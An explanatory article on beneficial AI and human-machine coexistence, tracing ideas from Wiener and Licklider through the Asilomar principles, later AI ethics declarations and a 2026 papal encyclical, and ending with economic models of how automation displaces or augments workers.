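# Beneficial AI and the coexistence of humans and intelligent machines: processes, methods and regulation

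## What "beneficial AI" and "coexistence" mean

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence whose development and use leave people better off in their own judgment. Coexistence means that people and capable machines share tasks, physical space or institutions on lasting terms that people can accept. The two ideas overlap, but one can hold without the other. If a company replaced all its staff with machines and compensated the workers so well that they preferred the result, the workers would benefit while sharing almost nothing with the machines. A town's residents might put up with driverless cars for decades and gain little from them. Around 2015, AI researchers began using "beneficial" to name a shared aim. The fear and hope behind the word are much older, and two Americans, Norbert Wiener and J.C.R. Licklider, expressed them when computers still filled rooms.

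### Wiener's warning and Licklider's hope

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. A large industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment, and *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) sets out the technical advice he could have given. A small, cheap, fast computer would take in readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. It would turn shafts and drive other machinery in response, and sensors would feed the position of those shafts back into it as new data. Wiener had no doubt that this led to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car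 assembly line. He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years. If a war forced manufacturers to replace workers who had gone into the armed forces, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

Wiener turned the company down. He thought his refusal would achieve little, since other people would soon have the same idea, so he gave Reuther two options and promised to support either. The union could help to make the machines and ensure that the profits went to an organisation that served labour, or it could try to suppress the idea altogether. He compared the machines to slaves, arguing that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, has to accept the working conditions of slaves.

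Wiener's warning concerned ownership as much as machinery. He expected disaster if industry as it then stood took control of the new plants. In an essay from the same year, which the website BeyondTHC quotes from an article by the journalist John Markoff, he predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners combined the machines with the value they already placed on human beings. Time's *Science Come the Revolution*, a report on one of his lectures, noted that critics dismissed him as an alarmist. His forecast was partly right. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a later assessment, says that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation from the 1960s, 160,000 of them members of Reuther's union. That timing fits his forecast of ten to twenty years fairly well. The lasting mass unemployment he predicted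 did not follow, and neither did the joint planning with organised labour that he had wanted.

In 1957 Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, logged what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate, but he concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people, and that a person and a computer working closely together would think better than the person alone.

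Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events that nobody had planned for. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. He contrasted this with the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, whose designers, as he saw it, had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The remaining operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there, he wrote, "more to help than to be helped".

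Licklider argued for partnership because people were flexible but slow, while computers were fast and accurate but rigid. That argument weakens as machines become more flexible. Although the best geometry program of the time proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, he conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He proposed symbiosis for the interim, which he thought might last ten years or five hundred.

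### How "beneficial" became the field's word

For most of the following half-century, AI researchers concentrated on getting their programs to work and left their uses to others. The Future of Life Institute, a small charity founded in 2014, set out to change this. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it gathered AI researchers, company founders, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with no press present and a rule against repeating what anyone had said without permission. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives three hours each to the labour market, the prospects for human-level AI, the possibility of runaway growth in machine intelligence, and law and ethics. The labour market session was about how to reap AI's economic gains while limiting the harm to workers. Its listed speakers and panellists came from universities, a consultancy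 and an AI company, and none came from a trade union, the audience Wiener had thought he needed most.

An open letter followed within days. The first signatories of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, included over 70 scientists and safety researchers, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced $10 million on 15 January for research grants to support the letter's aims. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the text that winter.

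The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that AI research had so far focused mostly on techniques that were neutral about their purpose. The letter called for more work on making systems "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This explanation covers robustness better than benefit. Wiener's automatic factory would do exactly what its owner wanted, but he objected to what would then happen to everyone else. An attached document with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), gave examples of research that might help, and the letter called for economists and lawyers to take part in this research alongside computer scientists.

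OpenAI adopted the same aim when it started as a non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges and Musk and Sam Altman as its chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Its founders also wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as widely and evenly as possible. The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) added the condition "as is possible safely", which no longer appears on OpenAI's own page.

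In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California. This time the organisers wanted a text that the participants could agree on, and the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they produced it. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, listed the views they found, and reduced the list to draft principles by looking for overlap. Before the meeting they surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar small groups discussed each principle, improved some, added others, and wrote rival versions of several. The organisers then surveyed everyone present on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

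A 90 per cent threshold is high, but it measures agreement among people the organisers had brought together from universities and industry, and it favours wording loose enough for nearly everybody to accept. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme at the engineering body IEEE, said in *John C. Havens Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the more universal a principle becomes, the less specific and practical it is likely to be. Signatories also had different priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the list but worried far more about job loss than about machines escaping control.

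The opening principle made beneficial intelligence the goal of AI research, but the people Conn (2017) interviewed for *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about the word "beneficial". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, found its meaning unclear, because benefit means different things to different people and hardly anything benefits everybody. Havens liked the word for nearly the same reason, because anyone who uses it has to say who benefits and what takes priority. He proposed that developers choose perhaps ten published measures of wellbeing, such as those in the OECD's Better Life Index, and show that their system improved them. This would make the claim of benefit checkable, although somebody would still have to choose the measures. The definition of beneficial AI addresses part of Lin's complaint with the phrase "by their own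 lights", which means that the people affected judge whether they are better off. It does not settle whose judgement prevails when one group gains and another loses, and documents on AI ethics differ on this question.

### Three ways of living with machines

People can coexist with machines at work, in the street and in public institutions, and good terms mean something different in each.

**Sharing tasks.** In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two tools for aircraft repair. With the first, a mechanic uploads photographs and notes on a fault, the program suggests which tests to run, and the mechanic decides what to do and does the repair. The second gives an untrained person instructions for each step, and the economists expect it to lower mechanics' pay. A person and a machine share the job in both cases, so sharing alone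 does not make the terms acceptable.

**Sharing physical space.** Driverless cars share crossings with people on foot, and their makers' most obvious duty is to keep the cars from hitting anyone. Havens argued in his interview that safety should also cover the data a car collects about the faces, eyes and bodies of the people inside.

**Sharing institutions.** When a judge consults a program's assessment before ruling on a case, the defendant has an interest in how the program reached its result and in who answers for a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for explanations in such cases that a competent human authority can audit. They also list the legal status of AI systems among the questions that need research.

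Most of the dispute over coexistence concerns tasks, and three terms recur in it. Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do, as when a robot installs the cabling in an office block. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more capable at a task the person still does, as when an electrician swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. New task creation means that technology creates work for people that did not exist before, as computer networks and fibre optics did for electricians. The examples come from Acemoglu and colleagues, who add that most real technologies combine several of these effects. Licklider's symbiosis was a form of augmentation, and Wiener's factory was full automation.

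### Benefit for all from machines that outperform people

OpenAI combined both ideas in its 2018 Charter. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These are compatible, because people might be glad to let machines do most paid work if they kept a good share of what the machines produced. A machine that outperforms a person also won't always replace one, since it may cost more or customers may prefer a human. But most adults receive their share of the economy's output as pay. If employers need far fewer of them, the benefit has to reach them another way, such as through taxes and public payments or part-ownership of the machines. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to spreading the benefits broadly and avoiding undue concentrations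 of power, but it makes no promise about jobs or wages and doesn't specify how the benefits would reach people who lose paid work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and in her view the definition puts productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Her objection matters for coexistence as well as for measurement, because a laboratory that takes this definition as its target will measure its progress by how much paid work its systems do better than people.

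OpenAI's leaders have since changed their emphasis. In April, Altman (2026) repeated the mission in *Our principles* without the work-based definition, and suggested that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the gains. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous, and gave people the work of setting direction and deciding what is worth doing, which is close to the role Licklider gave them in 1960. The same document lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and they expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant part of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. OpenAI is thus trying to automate a growing part of research itself, whereas Licklider wanted to hand over the plotting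 and calculating around it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI. The term once had contractual force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman now calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he still expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but OpenAI's newest model cannot.

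That model, GPT-6 Astra, operates ordinary software directly and can lay out a circuit board, format a legal contract or draft a tax return, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

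## What AI ethics documents say about benefit, control and work

After the Asilomar principles, trade unions, universities, governments, international bodies and technology firms published their own lists from 2017 onwards. Most of these dealt with the same three questions: who should benefit from AI, who decides what people delegate to machines, and whether machines may replace people. The texts use similar wording on the first question. On the third, they range from acceptance to near-prohibition, and the strictest wording dates from 2026.

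AI ethics documents are written for different readers. UNI Global Union, a federation representing more than 20 million workers, mostly in services, wrote its *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) as a list of demands for shop stewards to take to employers. In Canada, a university team held some 15 workshops with over 500 citizens, experts and others before publishing *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Three days after OECD ministers adopted it, a Beijing research academy released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Also in 2019, Japan's Cabinet Office published the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which is addressed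 to legislators and officials. IBM offers its principles as a promise to clients and a model for other companies. In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation to its member states.

The table compares these eight texts. Numbers in brackets refer to the Asilomar principles.

| Text | Who should benefit | Who decides what machines do | May machines replace people? |
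|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, Future of Life Institute, 2017 | As many people as possible (14), with prosperity shared broadly (15) | Humans choose how and whether to delegate decisions (16) | No rule. Asks how automation can raise prosperity while people keep their resources and purpose (2) |
| UNI Global Union, 2017 | As many people as possible, with prosperity spread "broadly and equally" | People and companies keep control, and machines remain tools in law | Expects displacement. Companies must offer retraining and chances to change jobs |
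| *Montréal Declaration*, 2018 | All sentient beings | A human takes the final decision on matters affecting a person's life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit | Not in duties that depend on good human relationships |
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | People and the planet, with benefits broadly and fairly shared | AI actors provide for human agency and oversight | Expects displacement. Governments should ensure a fair transition |
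| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019 | All mankind and the environment | No clause on delegation. Systems should be controllable | Calls for caution in promoting uses that may hit employment hard |
| Japan's Cabinet Office, 2019 | All people, without unfair concentration of wealth | People using AI decide for themselves how to use it | Yes, for some human labour |
| IBM | Many people, "not just an elite few" | People remain responsible for decisions | AI should "augment, not replace, human intelligence" |
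| UNESCO, 2021 | Everyone, with special attention to disadvantaged groups | Humans may cede control in limited contexts but keep ultimate responsibility | Expects job losses. States should arrange retraining and safety nets |

### Who should benefit, and who judges

The union federation UNI Global Union listed a news report on the Asilomar principles among its sources and copied principles 14 and 15 almost word for word. Its one important change was to add "and equally" to the Asilomar wording that prosperity should be "shared broadly". In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Bill Hibbard (2017), an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, had pointed out that sharing under the original wording could mean subsistence welfare for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of large AI systems. Equal distribution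 would rule this out, although the federation did not explain whether it meant equal incomes, equal access or something looser.

The Montréal Declaration instead calls for AI to produce benefits for all "by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities". Growth that made everyone a little richer but widened the gap between rich and poor would not meet this standard. The declaration also has the broadest range of beneficiaries of the eight documents, since "all sentient beings" includes animals.

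Two of the texts let people decide for themselves what counts as a benefit. UNESCO wants AI to improve the quality of life and lets "individuals or groups" define what that means, as long as their definition violates nobody's rights. However, a group's leaders may define a good life in a way that some members reject. The Montréal Declaration puts the individual first. It requires that AI let people pursue their own idea of a life worth living, and that public institutions not use AI to promote or discredit any particular idea. The Beijing AI Principles call for research to serve "the overall interests of mankind" but do not specify who speaks for those interests.

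### Who decides what to delegate

Asilomar principle 16 lets "humans" choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, but it doesn't specify which humans. A company whose managers choose to let a program rank job applicants complies with the principle, even if the applicants had no choice. Japan's version has the same gap because it protects the judgement of whoever is using the AI, which excludes a worker under automated supervision.

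Under UNI's principles, workers should have a say before an employer introduces an AI system, a right to an explanation when AI plays a part in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and a right to appeal to a human. The Montréal Declaration reserves the final decision for a human wherever it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, but only "where time and circumstance permit". That condition could excuse many automated decisions, because employers often buy these systems to save time. Under the declaration, citizens should also have the opportunity and skills to debate the aims and limits of important public AI systems.

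The OECD's text relies more on safeguards than on a right to decide whether AI is used. Its 2024 revision stressed that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. This power helps once something has gone wrong, but it does not give workers or the public a say in whether an organisation should hand the task to AI.

### Whether machines may replace people

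Japan's text is the most open about accepting the replacement of some human labour, which it treats, along with assistance from AI, as a way of expanding people's abilities. Japan had its own reasons for this, since the introduction lists a falling birth rate, an ageing population and a shortage of workers among the problems that AI might help to solve. The council behind the principles had 25 members, including people from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Sony's research laboratory, but its membership list includes nobody from a trade union.

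The group of more than 50 experts whose work fed into the OECD text did include trade unionists. The text calls for a "fair transition for workers" through social dialogue, meaning talks between governments, employers and workers' representatives. It mentions training throughout working life, social protection for displaced workers and access to new jobs. The difference in membership may explain part of the difference in wording, though two cases are too few to prove it. Neither text calls for employers to keep jobs that machines could do.

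The Montréal Declaration comes closer to doing so. Under its solidarity principle, developers must aim for systems that collaborate with people on complex tasks, and organisations should not use AI to replace people in duties that require "quality human relationships". Health services must take account of a patient's relationships with family and staff. The Declaration's lead author told Canadian parliamentarians that other documents had no solidarity principle, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The clause on replacing people would help a nurse or a primary school teacher but do little for a warehouse worker, since it covers only work that depends on relationships.

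The Beijing drafters asked for a "cautious attitude" towards promoting applications that could have huge effects on employment, and encouraged new forms of work that draw on human strengths. They called their wider outlook "Optimizing Symbiosis", using Licklider's word. The text has limited official weight. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019) noted that China's State Council had neither written nor endorsed it, although the academy had the backing of the science ministry.

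IBM's promise that AI will "augment, not replace, human intelligence" is about intelligence, not employment, although it sounds like the firmest of the eight. If a company gave half its accountants a powerful assistant and dismissed the other half, it would augment the intelligence of those who stayed, and the principle would not protect the rest. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* adds that people keep responsibility for decisions, which protects a role but not a number of jobs. IBM's page on its approach to responsible technology refers to augmenting "human capabilities" and omits the words "not replace". IBM also opposes taxing automation as a substitute for investment in skills, and asks governments to support retraining by employers.

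### How common these commitments are

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, mapped the guidelines that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued over about five years. They found a global convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, a weaker demand than doing good. Benefit, human control and employment are not among the five. Justice could cover the sharing of gains, and responsibility could cover some of what other texts call control, but work has no obvious place on the list. They also found that the guidelines differed on what the shared principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice.

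The eight texts in the table are prominent examples, not a random sample, and they emphasize benefit more than that list does. All eight call for AI's benefits to reach many people or everyone. Seven give humans the role of deciding, supervising or taking final responsibility, while the Beijing principles call only for AI to be controllable. Three (Montréal, Beijing and IBM) discourage the replacement of humans in some form, and three more (UNI, the OECD and UNESCO) call on companies or governments to soften its effects. None of the eight forbids employers from replacing workers. Luengo-Oroz (2019), of the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, argued that solidarity should become a core principle of AI development, supported by a global safety net.

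### From shared prosperity to a "race to replace"

In March 2026 a coalition of American religious, conservative, progressive and labour groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The preamble describes two paths. On one, a "race to replace", machines replace people as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the other, trustworthy and controllable tools add to what people can do. The declaration sets out 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and responsibility and accountability for AI companies.

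Its signatories include people who rarely agree on other matters, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, also signed, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to write the Montréal Declaration. The site lists 904 further individuals and 313 organisations. According to a press release from the Future of Life Institute, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the participants drafted the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

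The institute had also coordinated the Asilomar principles, so the two texts show how its position changed in nine years. The sentence "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" appears in both, but in 2026 it follows the statement that humanity must remain in control. Broadly shared prosperity also appears in both, but the 2026 text puts it under the heading on concentrated power. The treatment of automation changed most. The 2017 text included a question for researchers about how to "grow our prosperity through automation" while people kept their resources and purpose. In 2026 the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the new movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans".

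The Asilomar text allowed the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The Declaration would prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute had moved towards prohibition in steps. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and a 2025 statement called for the prohibition that the Declaration repeats. The Asilomar text had also left AI's legal status as a question for research, while the Declaration rejects legal personhood. Invited experts had agreed the 2017 list, whereas the 2026 text came from a political coalition, so the new wording reflects the partners' concerns as well as a change of mind at the institute. The institute also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million at around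 the time of the Declaration.

None of the Declaration's 33 principles bars an employer from automating a worker's job, despite the alarm in the preamble. The closest one requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, but does not specify whether a vote, a law or a union agreement would count. Other clauses are much more specific, calling for an off-switch on powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain harms to children.

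The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, filled part of this gap. Its Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles in a supplemental statement, then added that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable. It wants workers to help decide when and how employers introduce the technology, so that it "does not lead to the displacement of workers". UNI had expected displacement in 2017 and asked for retraining. The AFL-CIO wants to prevent it, and lists eight kinds of policy, among them:

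- stronger collective bargaining
- limits on harmful uses of AI at work
- protection for copyright
- training designed around workers
- a voice for workers in AI research and development

The coalition also cites opinion polls, including a survey of 1,004 likely American voters in which 80 per cent chose human control with strong oversight and 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Those two options leave out most positions in between. The results the coalition highlights concern control, children, legal responsibility and superintelligence, so they are poor evidence of what voters think about replacing workers.

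### The Pope's demand for verifiable measures

Pope Leo XIV made work central to *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or letter setting out Catholic teaching. It marks 135 years since *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo wrote about the condition of industrial workers. The passage on automation begins with working conditions (paragraph 150). Leo writes that AI could take over dull tasks, but that it often makes workers keep pace with machines, reduces their skills and puts them under automated surveillance. He wants designers to build systems around the person and not around performance alone.

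In paragraph 151, he describes unemployment as a grave evil that the state has a particular duty to address. He sees companies innovating only to cut costs, and a few specialists receiving very high pay while wages fall for many others. In paragraph 152, he accepts that machines may relieve people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks, but he says that protecting employment "must remain the general rule" and that higher profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs. This position goes further than any of the eight earlier texts, but it leaves room for exceptions, since "general rule" and "systematically" would both need interpretation before anyone could apply them to a particular factory.

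Leo does not expect one solution to suit every country. In paragraph 153 he contrasts rich societies that automate fast and chaotically with regions where badly paid labour and partial technology coexist, and calls for local measures, progressive redistribution and new rights to essential goods. In paragraph 154 he argues that redistribution would not be enough, because work gives people relationships, daily purpose and a way to contribute. A rich society that employed only a small part of its population would therefore, in his view, still be impoverished. Just before this passage he calls work "a requirement of the human condition" and says financial help cannot be the only response to poverty.

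Workers who preferred generous compensation to their old jobs would be better off by their own judgment, but in Leo's view they would have lost something of value. His supporters can point to people who would take the money and later miss what their jobs gave them. The encyclical bases its argument on religious teaching about the person and does not measure how many people would miss their jobs and how many would not.

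In paragraph 155, Leo credits unions, cooperatives and welfare organisations with better labour laws, but says they are not enough on their own to deal with the changes that AI is driving. He asks politicians, unions, businesses and scientists to develop shared rules quickly, including international ones, and asks unions to represent people in new types of employment. His most concrete proposal, in paragraph 156, is that every introduction of automation or AI should come with "verifiable measures to protect the employment, retraining and participation of workers". He also calls for public policies that open training to everyone, so that individuals do not bear the whole burden of adapting, and wants companies to count the quality and dignity of work among their measures of success.

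The word "verifiable" sets this demand apart from the older texts. It implies that someone could compare a company before and after it installed a system to find out how many people kept their jobs, who received training and whether workers took part in the decision. Leo does not specify an inspector, thresholds or penalties. Paragraph 164 adds criteria for the wider economy. When algorithms influence lending, hiring or access to services, people should be able to understand and contest the decisions, and someone should oversee them. Investment in skills and infrastructure should accompany innovation, and taxes, social protection and industrial policy should correct the concentration of wealth and power.

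### Vague wording and missing enforcement

Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar principles, and his objections also apply to most later AI ethics documents. Under Principles 10 and 11, AI should conform to human values, but people have conflicting interests and the principles offer no way to balance them. Under Principle 17, those who control powerful AI should respect the processes on which a healthy society depends, but people disagree about what a healthy society is. The public would have to trust a technological elite to settle these ambiguities fairly, and Hibbard thought history gave little reason for such trust. He wanted developers to make the purpose and workings of every advanced system public, and cited Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. Disclosure would help outsiders catch broken promises, but people would still need a way to choose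 between conflicting values.

The reading guide in the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concedes that its principles are "general and abstract", but says that people can't interpret them in just any way and that lawyers and politicians can translate them into rules. Constitutions work similarly, and courts have given their broad phrases fairly definite meanings over time. But courts have the power to decide disputes and enforce their decisions, and no body has that power for the Declaration.

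Vagueness and lack of enforcement are separate problems, so a specific rule may still lack enforcement. UNI proposed that every AI system contain an algorithm called "8798", after the international labour conventions 87 and 98, which protect the right to form unions and to bargain collectively. If a system failed the check, its operators would have to shut it down. The rule and the penalty are both specific, but UNI did not explain how software would detect a breach of either convention or who would make a reluctant company install the algorithm.

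Defenders of principles answer that some have become law, but the evidence is mixed. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in the policy database AGORA, covers a California resolution that supports all 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's view and places no duties on companies. The OECD states that its recommendations are not legally binding, although it expects governments that adhere to them to do their best. Its 2024 review found that governments used the text as a reference when making national policy. The European Union's AI Act goes further and makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. This is a success for the control clauses, but there is no equivalent requirement for the clauses on replacement.

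Trade unions have reason to doubt that voluntary guidance will close that gap. From the start, TUAC, the union committee that advises the OECD, supported the organisation's project to produce detailed advice on how companies should check their AI for harm. But in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the committee concluded that the published advice failed to deliver on its potential. Courts can protect workers without relying on AI principles. The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* reports that a Hangzhou court ruled in April 2026 that replacing an employee with AI is not a valid ground for dismissal. This rule is firmer than the "cautious attitude" of the Beijing principles.

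Collective agreements answer the charge on employment better than the declarations do. UNI wrote its principles for unions to put into such agreements, and admitted in 2017 that only a few company agreements anywhere contained these rights. By 2024 it had a database of agreements with clauses on AI and algorithmic management, which the OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* describes. Public Services International, a federation of public-sector unions, runs a similar collection. Unlike the declarations, an agreement has two named parties, a procedure for disputes and someone with a reason to complain. It could easily include Leo's verifiable measures, as a minimum number of jobs, hours of paid training or a seat on the committee that chooses the software. But agreements protect only workers whose employers have signed,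 and a collection of clauses cannot show how many jobs those clauses have saved.

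## How replacing workers differs from helping them

Applying IBM's promise to "augment, not replace, human intelligence" or the Pope's rule that employment deserves protection requires a way to tell technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. Whole jobs are too broad a unit for this. A nurse, for example, takes blood, reassures patients and fills in forms. If a machine takes over the forms, she may become more useful at the rest, or the hospital may need fewer nurses. Economists who study automation therefore start from tasks.

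### Production as a set of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or by capital, which here means machines and software. Automation moves a task from labour to capital and affects wages in two opposite ways. Workers lose the income that the task used to bring them (the displacement effect). But firms automate to cut costs, and lower costs raise output, which increases demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines bring labour back into production (the reinstatement effect).

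To see how the three combine, suppose a simplified economy has 100 tasks, each of which always earns one per cent of total income for whoever does it. Total wages then equal output multiplied by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers.

| Stage | Tasks done by people | Output | Total wages | Income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 of 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Machines take over 10 more tasks | 50 of 100 | 110 | 55 | 55 |
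| 10 new human tasks replace 10 machine tasks | 60 of 100 | 110 | 66 | 44 |

Automation raises this economy's output from 100 to 110 but cuts workers' share of it from 60 to 50 per cent, so wages fall from 60 to 55. Wages would have risen by 6 if workers had kept their old share, but the smaller share takes away 11. Output would have had to grow by a fifth, to 120, to keep wages level. The growth required increases as automation proceeds, and going from 50 human tasks to 40 would require output to grow by a quarter. Workers therefore have most to fear from machines that are only slightly cheaper than they are, because these machines replace them completely in the tasks they take over but add little to output.

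The last row holds output at 110, although new tasks would normally raise it. It also gives only total wages. The people who get the new tasks may not be the people who lost the old ones, and American history suggests they often weren't. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, much of this new work was in factories and offices, where automation was also removing jobs. After that, new work appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which often require a degree, while the jobs that disappeared were largely in production and clerical work.

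The labour share in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite continual automation. Between 1981 and 2016 it fell from 74 to 46 per cent in manufacturing and from 58 to 52 per cent across the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In their model, automation always lowers the labour share and new tasks always raise it, so whether the share rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

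### Five kinds of technology

In their 2026 paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to five kinds of technology. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
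| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs cables | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A finger sensor lets a technician read blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics require new kinds of installation | Rises | Rises | Yes |

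Augmentation, the outcome that most ethics documents prefer, is rated only "ambiguous" because it can lower the price of the work. Suppose an electrician wires ten rooms a week at $100 each and earns $1,000, and a better tool then lets her wire fifteen. If competition pushes the price down to $80 a room, she earns $1,200, but if it falls to $60, she earns $900 for wiring 50% more rooms. Customers gain in both cases because they pay less per room.

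Expertise earns a good wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in three days, whereas a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. This explains why workers welcome some kinds of automation and fight others. Hollywood's screenwriters accepted word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to lower the market value of storytelling itself.

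The economists apply the same test to imagined tools for aircraft repair. American mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024, largely because federal certification takes long training. If a tool could instruct untrained people to do the work, airlines would have no reason to pay for certified skill, even if they hired more people. A tool that advises trained mechanics could help them take on rarer faults and learn faster. It would also let novices do work once reserved for their seniors, so it is partly an expertise-levelling tool, and the most experienced mechanics might be worse off. A third tool would train aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers would not undercut existing workers.

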